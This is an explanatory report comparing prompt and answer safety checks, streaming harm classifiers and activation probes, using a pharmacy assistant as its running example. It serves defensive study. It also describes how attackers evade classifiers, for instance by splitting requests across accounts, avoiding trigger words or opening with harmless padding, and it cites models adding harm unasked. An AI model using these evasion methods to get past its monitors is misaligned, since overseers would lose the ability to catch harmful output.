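Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, use a notation that makes the difference clear. Let *x* be the prompt, *y* the answer, and *h*(*x*, *y*) equal 1 if the exchange is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A model can give many different answers to the same prompt, so the most an input check can estimate is the chance of harm across all of them:

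$$P(\text{harm} \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, h(x,y)$$

An output check can judge the answer the model actually wrote. This matters little when the harm comes from what the user wants, because the prompt then usually shows whether harm is likely, but it matters a great deal when the model makes an occasional mistake. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a wrong dose once in every 1,000 times a parent asks about paracetamol. Even a perfect input check would give all 1,000 questions the same risk score, 0.001, and could stop the wrong answer only by also blocking the 999 right ones.

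### Threats that show in the prompt

An openly harmful request, such as one asking how to make methamphetamine from cold tablets, is the easiest kind for an input check to catch. If the model complies, the harm also shows in the answer.

Blocking harmful prompts also stops many exchanges that would have ended well. For *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), Hu, Wei and Atluri collected answers to 1,250 prompts from two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1, with content filtering turned off. Trained annotators rated each prompt and each answer separately for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, on a four-point scale from safe to high. When the prompt was harmful, the answer was less severe than the prompt 89 percent of the time. An input check that blocked every harmful prompt would have prevented some harmful answers, but also any supportive reply to a person who mentioned self-harm.

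Instructions hidden in a document are harder to find, because the customer's message is harmless and the input check has to cover everything the software has looked up. Their effect on the answer may be obvious, such as a link to an unknown website, or subtle, such as a preference for one brand of painkiller.

Specialised detectors seem to do well on this threat. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 checking systems, found that the detector PIGuard caught 92.1 percent of prompts containing hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of harmless ones. The best general-purpose language model caught 69.2 percent, though the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful content, not hidden instructions. The comparison didn't cover real traffic or agents, which can make mistakes in their actions as well as their text. A detector that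 did well in the comparison may still miss a one-line instruction in a forty-page document.

Personal data that a customer sends to the model may appear only in the prompt, since the answer need not repeat it. If a pharmacy rents its model from another company, a card number pasted into the prompt has already left the pharmacy by the time the request is waiting in the model's queue, so running the input check then is too late. The pharmacy has to finish the check on its own systems before it sends the request, and the customer has to wait while it runs.

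### Threats that first appear in the answer

A customer might ask when a prescription will be ready, and the software might look up the wrong record and give the model somebody else's address. The customer's question doesn't reveal the mistake. An output check can recognise an address by its form, but the form doesn't show whose it is. The branch's address is harmless and the customer's own may be too, so the check also needs the customer's identity.

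A prompt may hint that the user wants copyrighted text, but in Microsoft's "Hey Jude" example the prompt still passed every filter. Such text is also difficult to recognise in the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open-weight safety classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba. The classifiers sorted unsafe text into most categories of harm well but struggled with copyright, which the report attributes to a shortage of examples.

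False or dangerous advice after an innocent question can get past checks on both the prompt and the answer. A safety classifier detects types of content, and an answer with a wrong dose is the same type of content as one with the right dose. Waibl and colleagues did not verify the harmful claims in their own test answers, because the job of these systems is "not to audit factual accuracy". Moving a standard safety classifier from the prompt to the answer would not protect the mother who asks about her four-year-old. The pharmacy would need another kind of output check, such as software that compares every dose in an answer with the leaflet.

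Models also add harmful material that nobody requested. In the study by Hu and colleagues, 40 answers were more severe than their prompts, and 32 of those followed prompts that the annotators had rated safe. An operator that checked answers only after harmful prompts would have missed those 32, or 23 percent of the 141 harmful answers. Of the missed answers, 29 were at the lowest harmful grade and three were at the middle grade. All seven answers at the top grade followed harmful prompts.

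In real traffic, harmless prompts might account for far more than 23 percent of harmful answers. About two thirds of the prompts in the study were harmful by design, whereas almost all prompts from ordinary users are harmless. Of the study's roughly 400 harmless prompts, about 8 percent led to a harmful answer. However, the annotators wrote their prompts to fit the four categories of harm, so even the harmless ones were probably closer to harmful topics than an everyday question, such as one about opening hours.

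### Threats that build up over many exchanges

A person sliding into a crisis might mention poor sleep on Monday, a quarrel on Wednesday and a feeling of being a burden the week after. The signs are all in the prompts, but no single prompt looks alarming. An input check that reads earlier turns can detect the pattern within one chat, but it can do so across several chats only if the operator keeps a record of them.

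An assistant's answers can contribute to harm even if none of them breaks a rule, for instance if the assistant agrees a little more each time with a user who says nothing will improve. A check that can only block also handles this threat poorly, because the user needs an offer of help more than an error message.

A harmful project split into ordinary-looking requests, like the questions in OpenAI's break-in example, can be just as hard to detect. Dutt and colleagues point out that even within a single conversation, a filter can classify each turn as harmless. If the requests are spread over several accounts or several companies' models, perhaps nobody can connect them.

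Weak signs can add up to useful evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 has a harmful project, and that these users are 1.5 times as likely as others to send a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that its sender has a harmful project from 0.001 to 0.0015 percent, which is far too low to act on. Twenty independent requests would multiply the odds by about 3,300 (1.5 to the 20th power) and raise the chance to roughly 3 percent, well above the 0.8 percent at which a review became worthwhile in the earlier cost example. But the true chance would be lower because the requests wouldn't be independent. A security consultant, for example, might send all twenty for one legitimate job.

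Repeated blocks are probably a stronger sign. In Anthropic's public test of its classifiers in February 2025, 339 people who got past at least one question had more than 300,000 chats, and four of them eventually got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic did not change the classifiers during the test, but noted that in normal operation it could look for users who repeatedly trigger them and investigate more closely.

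The table applies to systems where the input check reads the current chat and any documents the software has looked up, and the output check reads each answer with its prompt.

| Threat | Input check | Output check | Review across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful request | Usually detects it | Detects it if the model complies | Shows repeated attempts |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Can detect them in the document | Detects them only if the answer changes noticeably | Can link several odd answers to one document |
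| Personal data sent to the model | Detects it, but must finish before the data leaves | Detects it only if the answer repeats it | Finds it after it has left |
| Personal data or copyrighted text in the answer | Finds a hint at most | Usually the first chance to detect it | Finds it after the user has read it |
| False or dangerous advice after an innocent question | Finds nothing | Detects it only by checking facts | Finds it if the reviewer knows the subject |
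| User in crisis over many turns | May detect it within one chat | May notice harmful replies within one chat | Can show the whole pattern |
| Project split into harmless-looking requests | Rarely detects it | Rarely detects it | Can detect it if one account sent the pieces |

### How well classifiers judge prompts and answers

A classifier can miss a threat even when it is visible in the text. Test results differ on whether prompts or answers are easier to judge, and much of the difference comes from the examples used.

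In the comparison by Waibl and colleagues, harmful prompts and harmful answers look equally easy to detect. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 94.9 percent of harmful prompts and 95.8 percent of harmful answers, and it flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts or 300 harmless answers. But the researchers left out borderline prompts and took their harmful answers from a model without safety training. Each harmful answer also came from a harmful prompt, so the test doesn't measure how well a classifier catches harmful answers to innocent questions.

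Training data may have the same gap. Kavumba and colleagues trained their classifier, StreamGuard, on four public collections and note that the unsafe answers in them all follow unsafe prompts. If that is typical, classifiers are trained on few unsafe answers to safe prompts, the cases where an output check is most necessary.

Answers look much harder to judge than prompts in the study by Hu and colleagues, which allows a direct comparison because it uses the same conversations and scale for both. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 Microsoft's published definitions of harm and compared its ratings with the annotators'. GPT-5 caught 92 percent of the annotators' harmful ratings for prompts but only 48 percent of those for answers. When GPT-5 rated something harmful, the annotators agreed 82 percent of the time for prompts and 23 percent for answers.

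Harmful answers were much rarer than harmful prompts, which explains part of the drop from 82 to 23 percent but not why GPT-5 missed half of the harmful answers. Of its 329 errors on answers, 47 percent involved educational or explanatory text, and another 43 percent were reactions to particular words. An answer that explains how to avoid an overdose shares many words with one that explains how to overdose. A prompt is usually shorter and states more plainly what the person wants.

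Developers usually report a guard model's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items it catches with the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. A perfect classifier scores 100. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 90.0 on English prompts and 83.9 on English answers. In Chinese, it scores lower on prompts (85.1) than on answers (87.1). StreamGuard scored 88.2 on prompts and 81.9 on answers judged as they streamed. These averages come from different collections of prompts and answers, so a gap of a few points may reflect the collections more than the task.

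The collections also use different definitions of a harmful prompt. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", between safe and unsafe, and the operator decides how to treat it. On the Aegis collection, Qwen3Guard scored 91.4 when controversial prompts counted as unsafe and 76.0 when they counted as safe. On OpenAI's collection, it scored 68.8 when they counted as unsafe and 81.3 when they counted as safe. For English answers, the choice changed the score by at most about six points.

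According to the Qwen Team, some test collections label borderline prompts as acceptable on the assumption that the model will answer them safely, while others label the same prompts as unacceptable so that harm is prevented at the prompt. The dispute over where to block therefore affects the test labels, and a prompt classifier can score badly just because it follows a different policy from the one behind the labels. The average of 90.0 uses whichever setting scored better on each collection. A deployer has to choose one setting, so its results will probably be somewhat worse.

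Input checks that look for disguised requests can also flag harmless ones. Every specialised jailbreak detector that Waibl and colleagues tested wrongly flagged, on average, more than a quarter of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak. These detectors seem to react to a prompt's unusual form instead of its purpose. General-purpose models wrongly flagged fewer of these prompts, a median of about 14 percent, but were slower.

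### Judging the prompt and the answer together

Anthropic's first paper on its Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, measured how much a second check adds. It used a random tenth of the queries that outside testers had used to attack a prototype. Without classifiers, a model trained to refuse gave harmful detail in response to about 14 percent of them. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2 percent, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5 percent. So the input classifier prevented most of the harmful answers, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest.

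These figures don't show what an output classifier would have achieved alone, and they come from a very strict system that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. In tests of each classifier separately, output classifiers did better on attacks with unfamiliar disguises than on those with familiar ones. Anthropic suggests that a disguise new to the input classifier could still lead to an answer that looked much like any other harmful answer. It also suggests that some disguises confused the model so badly that it wrote odd text, which looked suspicious.

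Attackers can adapt to separate input and output classifiers, since one checks only the prompt and the other only the answer. They can make either text look harmless when it is read without the other.

In 2026 Anthropic compared two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier. Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic recorded a serious failure when an attack got more than five answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The separate classifiers had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries. The exchange classifier had two in 226,000, less than half the rate, but cost about 50 percent more to run.

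Testers also needed longer to defeat the exchange classifier completely. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers to all eight questions at that level of detail, taking 27 hours on average. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The comparison favours the exchange classifier, but not conclusively. With so few failures, two equally good systems would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in four. A later system that also judged whole exchanges had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as the exchange classifier, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The two systems compared also protected different models, although Anthropic doubts that this affected the result much. A more serious problem is that the exchange classifier was a larger model than the output classifier it replaced,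 so some of the improvement may come from its size rather than from reading the prompt and answer together.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some possible models, no outside filter much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They also prove a related limit for filters on answers. The proofs don't establish how often filters fail on the models people use. Dutt and colleagues looked for a similar limit in practice and found that more filtering reduced harmful answers but never eliminated them. They identified harm mainly by keywords, so measurement errors may account for some of the remaining harmful answers.

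### What blocking only at the prompt leaves open

An operator that blocks only at the prompt is fairly well protected against openly harmful requests, personal data that customers paste in and, if it also scans the documents the model reads, hidden instructions. It remains exposed to leaked data and copyrighted text in answers, harmful detail that the model adds unasked, and false advice from the model. It can also miss a user's crisis or a harmful project that develops over several conversations.

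Reviewing answers later helps much more against a project split across conversations, which may take weeks, than against a leaked address or a wrong dose. Blocking prompts but reviewing answers later therefore makes more sense for a company worried about determined attackers than for one worried about its own model's mistakes.

The pharmacy belongs mainly in the second group, because most of its customers mean no harm and a wrong dose is probably the worst thing its assistant could give them. It could show answers about opening hours immediately and hold only passages that contain a dose or personal details until a dedicated check has passed them.

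## Whether a harmful answer can be recognised before it is finished

Holding a passage back for a check, or stopping a stream when the check fails, helps only if a classifier can judge unfinished text. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant what happens if somebody takes too much paracetamol, and the answer opens with two sentences about the liver. The same opening could lead to an explanation of when to call an ambulance or to advice on taking an overdose. If the classifier waits for more text, the customer sees more of a harmful answer, but if it reacts to the opening, it stops many good answers.

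Researchers have built classifiers that stop most harmful test answers early. How well these results carry over to a product depends heavily on where in an answer the harm begins. In most test collections, it begins almost immediately.

### Why classifiers trained on whole answers misjudge fragments

Most safety classifiers learn from complete answers, each with a single label. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained four models this way, then tested each on complete answers and on the same answers arriving one token at a time. On their main measure, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless answers), the models scored between 92.8 and 98.2 out of 100 on complete answers, but only 78.6 to 93.2 on fragments.

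The largest model's performance fell the most on fragments, because it raised more false alarms. It caught 98 percent of harmful answers from fragments, compared with 92 percent when it read them whole, but it also stopped 37 percent of harmless answers, up from 7 percent. An unfinished sentence can easily look alarming. For example, "Take the remaining twenty tablets" reads like dangerous advice if the model hasn't yet seen the next words, "back to the pharmacy".

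Training on fragments helps a classifier recognise harmful answers early. When Yu and colleagues trained their classifier, SentGuard, only on complete answers, it flagged 54 percent of the harmful answers in WildGuardTest, a public collection, at the first sentence. Adding fragments to the training raised that to 83 percent.

Without that training, even a capable general-purpose model is worse at recognising harmful answers early. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged complete answers nearly as well as SentGuard, with an average F1 of 86.1 across five collections, compared with SentGuard's 88.7. When the answers arrived sentence by sentence, GPT-5.5 flagged about 66 percent of the harmful ones within two sentences, while SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent. GPT-5.5 also wrongly flagged more than twice as many harmless answers.

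### What the tests measure

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a study of methods that read a model's activations, uses fairly typical measures. It reports recall, which is the share of harmful answers the classifier flags, and separately how many it flags before the model has finished writing. It also records how far into the answer the first alarm comes, as a share of the answer's length, and how many harmless answers the classifier flags, which would be false stops in a live product. Kavumba and colleagues also count late stops, where the first alarm comes after the end of the sentence in which the harm begins.

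The amount of harmful text a user sees depends on where the harm starts as well as where the check stops the answer, so the share of the answer read before an alarm does not measure exposure. Suppose a 400-token answer is harmful from token 10 and the check stops it at token 72. The classifier has read only 18 percent of the answer, but the user has seen 62 harmful tokens. If another answer of the same length turns harmful at token 300 and the check stops it at token 310, the classifier has read 78 percent of it, but the user has seen only 10 harmful tokens. Averages of the share read may also leave out answers the classifier never flagged, which have the greatest exposure.

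### Scoring every token

Li and colleagues addressed the training problem with a classifier called the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores each token as it arrives. Training it required a label for every token, which most public collections lack, so they produced the labels semi-automatically. A language model marked each sentence as harmful or harmless. Within the harmful sentences, software labelled words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left out function words such as prepositions. The collection, called FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and answers.

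During training the monitor also had to judge the complete answer from its last token, with a penalty if the two kinds of judgement conflicted, for instance if it called an answer harmful but none of the tokens in it. This lets knowledge of how answers end influence the scores in the middle. In use, only the token scores matter. The monitor stops the answer at the first token *i* for which

$$\sum_{j=1}^{i} \mathbf{1}\left[c_j \ge \theta\right] \ge k$$

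where *c* is a token's score, θ (theta) is the threshold for calling a token harmful, and *k* is the number of harmful tokens that triggers a stop. A larger *k* means fewer false stops but more missed answers. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased the share of stops that were right from about 84 to 98 percent, and reduced the share of harmful answers caught from 99 to 91 percent.

Three sizes of the monitor scored between 95.6 and 97.9 in macro F1, about as well as ordinary classifiers do on complete answers. The largest stopped 2.3 percent of harmless answers, compared with 37 percent for the model of the same size without this training. On average, the monitor stopped a harmful answer after reading 18 percent of it. Harmful answers in FineHarm average about 415 words, so that is roughly 75 words, enough to include a wrong dose.

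That average also includes some late stops. The monitor caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens and just over 80 percent within the first 30 percent. If it stopped the fastest half at 5 percent on average and the next 30 percent of answers at 20 percent, the remaining fifth must have averaged nearly 48 percent, or about token 190 of a 400-token answer.

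The labels are another weakness. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, checked them by hand for the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) and found substantial errors. Whether a word such as "tablet" is harmful usually depends on the sentence around it.

### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A classifier doesn't need to know which word is the first harmful one if it can estimate where the answer is heading. Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard to do this. They cut an answer off after *t* tokens and had four language models finish it four times each. An existing safety classifier scored all 16 completed answers from 0 to 1, and the average became the training target for that opening:

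$$\hat{v}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{m=1}^{16} O\left(x,\; y_{\le t},\; \tilde{y}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, the next term is the first *t* tokens of the answer, the last is one of the 16 continuations, and *O* is the classifier's score for the whole. If 12 of the 16 continuations of the paracetamol answer scored 1 and the others 0, the target would be 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this figure from the prompt and the opening, so it doesn't need to generate continuations when it runs. It also inherits any mistakes the classifier made.

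In a test on 813 harmful answers, StreamGuard, which forecasts harm, flagged 92.6 percent by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5 percent later and missed 4.9 percent. Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alibaba's classifier for streamed text, is built to detect the point at which an answer has already become harmful. Its version of the same size flagged 89.9 percent on time and missed 7.9 percent. Forecasting gained a few points, but an alarm that counts as on time can still come after a whole harmful sentence, which is long enough to state a dose.

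Stopping an answer based on a forecast also means cutting it off for something the model hasn't written. Ant Group's researchers tested how accurate such forecasts can be using SingProbe, a probe that scores each token for several kinds of risk. They took 500 openings that were still harmless, noted the probe's score at the end of each, and had the model continue each one eight times. About 2 percent of the continuations from the lowest-scoring openings were harmful, compared with 43 percent of those from the highest-scoring openings.

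The score is clearly informative, because answers in the highest-scoring group were harmful more often than the overall rate of 12 percent. But an operator that stopped every answer in that group would be wrong more often than right. It would make more sense to pause the answer or have the model try a different continuation. In a small experiment with 16 openings, discarding the highest-scoring half of the candidate continuations reduced the harmful share from about 76 to 53 percent. The operator also has to pay for generating the discarded text.

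### Releasing one checked sentence at a time

SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, checks an answer after each sentence. It holds tokens in a buffer until a sentence is complete. A classifier then judges the prompt and everything written so far while the model writes the next sentence, and the buffer releases the completed sentence only if it passes. This is held output, but the chunks end where sentences end instead of after a fixed number of tokens, so the classifier never has to judge "Take the remaining twenty tablets" without the rest of its sentence.

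The training data consist of 62,000 full and partial conversations. For harmful answers, Yu and colleagues took many of the fragments from around the first harmful sentence, to teach the classifier where an answer becomes harmful. The labels include "safe", "unsafe" and "uncertain", and an operator can choose either to stop at uncertain text or to keep monitoring.

On average across five collections, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of harmless ones. It flagged 96 percent of harmful answers from the first sentence in one collection, but only 55 percent in another. Depending on the collection, it wrongly flagged 4.5 to 15.2 percent of harmless answers and read about 5 to 27 percent of the text before raising an alarm.

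If SentGuard catches a harmful answer only at the second sentence, the customer has already received the first. That does no damage if the first sentence was a harmless introduction, but Yu and colleagues' figures don't distinguish harmless first sentences from harmful ones.

### Reading the model's activations

The classifiers described so far, apart from SingProbe, are separate models that have to process the answer themselves. A probe reuses numbers that the assistant's model has already computed. In Anthropic's example, a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model from Google needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, some 21,000 times as many.

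Checking an answer as it is generated adds little delay. Shu, Li and Xue (2026), in *Stop Early, Spend Less*, report that their checks take less than a millisecond per token. Their probe reads a single middle layer and reproduces most decisions of a strong separate classifier, but they describe it as "optimized for latency rather than accuracy". SingProbe lengthens the time between tokens by less than 0.5 percent. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for harm that the wording of a conversation alone doesn't reveal. It compares a model's activations with those behind safe answers to the same kind of prompt, and it added an average delay of 2.34 percent on 63 harmful prompts.

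Activations may also be better evidence about an unfinished answer than the text, because they partly reflect what the model will write next. *TrajGuard*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, found that a model's activations during a jailbreak move gradually towards regions associated with high risk, and give a stronger and steadier signal than the prompt does.

Accuracy still depends on the test data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), small classifiers that read the final layer of one 8-billion-parameter model scored an F1 of 99 on one test collection but 83 and 84 on two others. The study left testing their resistance to deliberate attacks for later work.

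SingProbe also estimates how likely each answer is to contain an invented claim, which would matter more to the pharmacy than most safety scores. On stored answers, it scored a false answer higher than a true one about 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. That fell to 73 percent when the model wrote its own answers. The score is too weak a basis for stopping an answer about doses, but it could help in choosing which claims to compare with the leaflet first.

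### Anthropic's production system

In January 2026 Anthropic published a detailed account of the classifiers it had built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against misuse for weapons projects. The first stage is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations from the model's layers for each token. One odd token can produce a high sum, so Anthropic trained the probe on an average over the latest 16 tokens, or about 12 words:

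$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

where *z* is the probe's raw score for a token. In operation the system uses a running average that counts recent tokens more heavily, because this requires storing only one number. Averaging reduces false alarms from isolated spikes, presumably at the cost of reacting a few words later.

Anthropic's training labels cover whole exchanges, so a harmless opening is labelled harmful if the answer later becomes harmful. If two answers begin with the same paragraph on laboratory safety, but one goes on to give a weapons recipe and the other remains a safety lesson, ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared paragraph at 50 percent. Anthropic therefore gives most weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful. The safety paragraph then hardly counts in the harmful answer, while a confident false alarm in the harmless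 one counts heavily.

If the smoothed score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second stage. There, a classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the text, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In Anthropic's tests on stored attacks, a probe and a text classifier together did better than either alone. Their outputs also agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that they detect different signs of harm.

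Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges.

Anthropic's 2025 version increased computation by 23.7 percent, compared with about 1 percent for the new one. That is about a 29-fold reduction in added computation. The company claims a 40-fold reduction because it compares the new system with a single exchange classifier, which used more computation than the 2025 design.

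The refusal rate fell from 0.38 percent in the 2025 version to 0.05 percent, but probably less of that drop is due to the new architecture than it seems. Anthropic also tested the older arrangement of separate input and output classifiers with new thresholds, and those classifiers flagged only 0.073 percent of production traffic, so different training or thresholds could account for most of the improvement.

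Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the new system and made about 198,000 attempts to break it. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours. They found no single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. One failure is too few to show that the probe made the system safer, because a system as strong as the previous two-stage version would have done this well about half the time.

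Paid human testing may also underestimate a well-equipped attacker. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find methods that worked across the forbidden questions on that previous version. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since met its goal of building an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its paid testers combined. It compared the two using reward programmes that ran against its biological weapons classifiers from April to September 2026.

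None of these results measures how much of a harmful answer a user sees before it is stopped. When Anthropic tested its probes on about 7,000 stored attacks, it counted an attack as stopped if the classifier raised a flag at any point in the answer, however much had come before. Anthropic acknowledges that this may make attacks look less successful than they were. This possible undercount matters less for weapons projects than it would for the pharmacy.

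Anthropic expects to rely more on monitoring models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more. Some of the company's production monitors build on tools that translate internal activity into words, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to use as a primary defence. A linear probe is simpler and tests for one narrow thing, but Anthropic's system depends on it heavily because about 94.5 percent of traffic gets no second check.

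### How much of a 400-token answer gets out

The exposure depends on how much harmful text the classifier needs before it reacts, and on what the software shows in the meantime. Let *T* be the length of the answer, *h* the number of harmless tokens before the harm begins, and *r* the number of harmful tokens the classifier needs. With a parallel check that takes *c* seconds, while the model writes *v* tokens a second, the exposure in tokens is

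$$E_{\text{parallel}} = \min\left(T-h,\; r + vc\right)$$

With held chunks of *n* tokens, and harm that starts at the beginning of a chunk, it is

$$E_{\text{held}} = n\left(\left\lceil \frac{r}{n} \right\rceil - 1\right)$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Holding text back reduces the exposure to zero only if a single chunk contains enough harmful text for the classifier to recognise it.

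Li and colleagues' average of 18 percent is 72 tokens of a 400-token answer. The table uses 72 tokens as *r* and ignores the time the check takes. At 80 tokens a second, each tenth of a second of checking would add 8 tokens. Microsoft's window of about 1,000 characters is roughly 227 tokens of English.

| Arrangement | Exposure if the harm begins at once | Exposure if 200 harmless tokens come first |
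|---|---|---|
| Held chunks of 50 tokens, and the classifier recognises the first harmful chunk | 0 | 0 |
| Held chunks of 50 tokens, and the classifier needs 72 harmful tokens | 50 | 50 |
| Parallel check, and the classifier needs 72 harmful tokens | 72 | 72 |
| Parallel check that acts at the limit of Microsoft's window | 227 | 200 |
| No block | 400 | 200 |

If the harm began halfway through the answer, a parallel check that took the full window Microsoft allows would not stop any of it, because the answer would end first. This is the worst case under Microsoft's guarantee, and the filter may well act sooner.

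If the classifier needs 72 tokens, holding the answer in chunks of 50 only reduces the exposure from 72 tokens to 50. Chunks of 100 would eliminate it, but if each check takes 0.1 seconds, they would delay the customer's first word by about 1.35 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for chunks of 50. A better classifier avoids that trade-off by reducing *r*.

These figures measure how much text is on the screen when a parallel check reacts, and a customer reading at a normal pace will have read much less than that.

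### Answers that turn harmful late

The table is based on the assumption that a classifier needs as much harmful text after a harmless opening as it does at the start. Most tests provide little evidence on this because so few of their answers begin harmlessly. In Kavumba and colleagues' test, the first sentence was the one marked as harmful in 91 percent of the 813 answers, which leaves about 73 with a harmless opening. StreamGuard was late or failed on about 60 answers, and the headline result would be the same even if all 60 were among those 73.

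FineHarm may still have this problem, even though its harmful words are spread roughly evenly from beginning to end, because harm that starts early and continues would produce the same pattern. About 46 percent of the sentences in its harmful answers are labelled harmful, and the answers average about 21 sentences. If the harmful sentences fell at random, the first would on average be about the second sentence, 10 percent of the way through, which would make stopping at 18 percent less impressive.

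Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. A classifier can therefore score well by flagging the first sentence because the prompt was harmful, before the answer contains anything harmful. In a live product, a classifier that did this would block refusals and supportive replies.

Researchers at Ant Group built a test called SingStreamBench to expose such shortcuts. The core version has 210 hand-checked examples. In some, background information or a disclaimer comes before the harmful passage. In others, the user asks several harmless questions along with a harmful one, so the answer starts out harmless. The collection also includes answers that are harmless throughout, such as refusals of harmful requests.

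The *SingProbe Technical Report* measures how often a token from the harmful part of an answer scores higher than a harmless token. The larger Qwen3Guard-Stream classifier, on its stricter setting, scored 95 percent on FineHarm and 87 percent on SingStreamBench. SingProbe scored about 95 and 96 percent on the same two benchmarks. A probe trained with Anthropic's weighting method scored 96 and 95 percent, while one that gave every token equal weight scored 95 and 92 percent.

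Probes and careful weighting therefore seem to handle late turns better than a classifier that reads only the text. The evidence is limited because Ant Group designed both the test and one of the probes that did best. Even a classifier that ranks tokens well can stop at the wrong one if the operator sets a poor threshold.

Some answers that become harmful late contain a word that signals the change. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that condemns poaching, then continues with "However" and offers a guide for people determined to do it anyway. Their monitor responded to that word. An attacker could ask the model to avoid such words, or to begin with a long, harmless introduction.

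### False stops, other languages and live traffic

The false-stop rate depends at least as much on the harmless text in the test as on the classifier. In Ant Group's test, the larger version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of a model's answers to maths problems, programming tasks and general questions. Kavumba and colleagues measured a rate of 4.6 percent on harmless answers that share many words with dangerous ones. The rate was 15.3 percent in one of the collections that Yu and colleagues used. The pharmacy's answers mention overdoses and dangerous combinations every day, so its rate would probably be well above the rate for maths problems.

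Results also look worse when a model writes new answers during the test instead of replaying stored ones. SingProbe's average F1 was 87 on stored answers, but 65 on new answers from the larger of Ant Group's two main test models and 47 on those from the smaller one. The report attributes much of the drop to the rarity of harmful answers, which makes each false alarm count for more. The reference labels in that test were also uncertain because they came from a vote among other classifiers.

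At least some of the evidence comes mainly from English. FriendliAI's *ProbGuard 0.6b* describes a small streaming classifier tested mainly in English and recommends also checking the complete answer where the risk is high. SentGuard uses punctuation to find the ends of sentences, but some languages, such as Thai, don't normally mark them that way. The amount of content in Microsoft's window also depends on the language, because a thousand Chinese characters can hold several times as much as a thousand English ones.

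Of the systems described here, only Anthropic's has results from real customers' traffic, and they cover one month and one group of subjects. They show how often the system raised a flag, but not how many harmful answers it missed, because nobody knows how many there were. The pharmacy could learn more about its own check by inserting wrong or harmful sentences at known places in ordinary answers, replaying those answers through the system, and counting how many tokens reach the screen before the check blocks the answer.

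## What detection after delivery has and has not prevented

After-the-fact review is the remaining safeguard when a live check misses a harmful answer or catches it only after the user has read it. Its record is mixed. AI companies have used it to shut down hacking and propaganda campaigns, usually after the campaigns had done some damage. In the two best-known failures, OpenAI's software had flagged one user months before a mass shooting, and the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that it had flagged their son for months, so late detection was not the main problem.

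### Four ways a late finding can help

A late review can still prevent harm in four ways, each of which depends on different conditions.

| How it helps | What it needs | At the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the same user's next step | The user still needs the assistant and can't easily return under another name | The chain closes the account of someone who has spent weeks asking how to turn cold tablets into drugs. |
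| Repairs the block for everyone | The failure is likely to recur in a recognisable form, and somebody finds it soon | A programmer corrects the source of a wrong children's dose. |
| Warns someone who can act | The operator knows whom to contact and trusts the flag enough to reveal a private conversation, and the person warned has time to help | A pharmacist phones the mother who received the wrong dose. |
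| Deters others | People know about the monitoring, expect it to catch them and have something to lose | Customers hear that the chain bans people who misuse the assistant. |

Finding a fault can take much longer than repairing it. Suppose parents ask the pharmacy's assistant 7,000 questions a week about children's doses, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong. A pharmacist who reads 100 randomly chosen answers every Friday has less than a 10 percent chance each week of seeing a wrong one. Finding the first would take about ten weeks on average, and by then about 70 families would have received a wrong answer. Software that compares every logged dose with the leaflet could find the fault on the first night.

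### How quickly the harm is done

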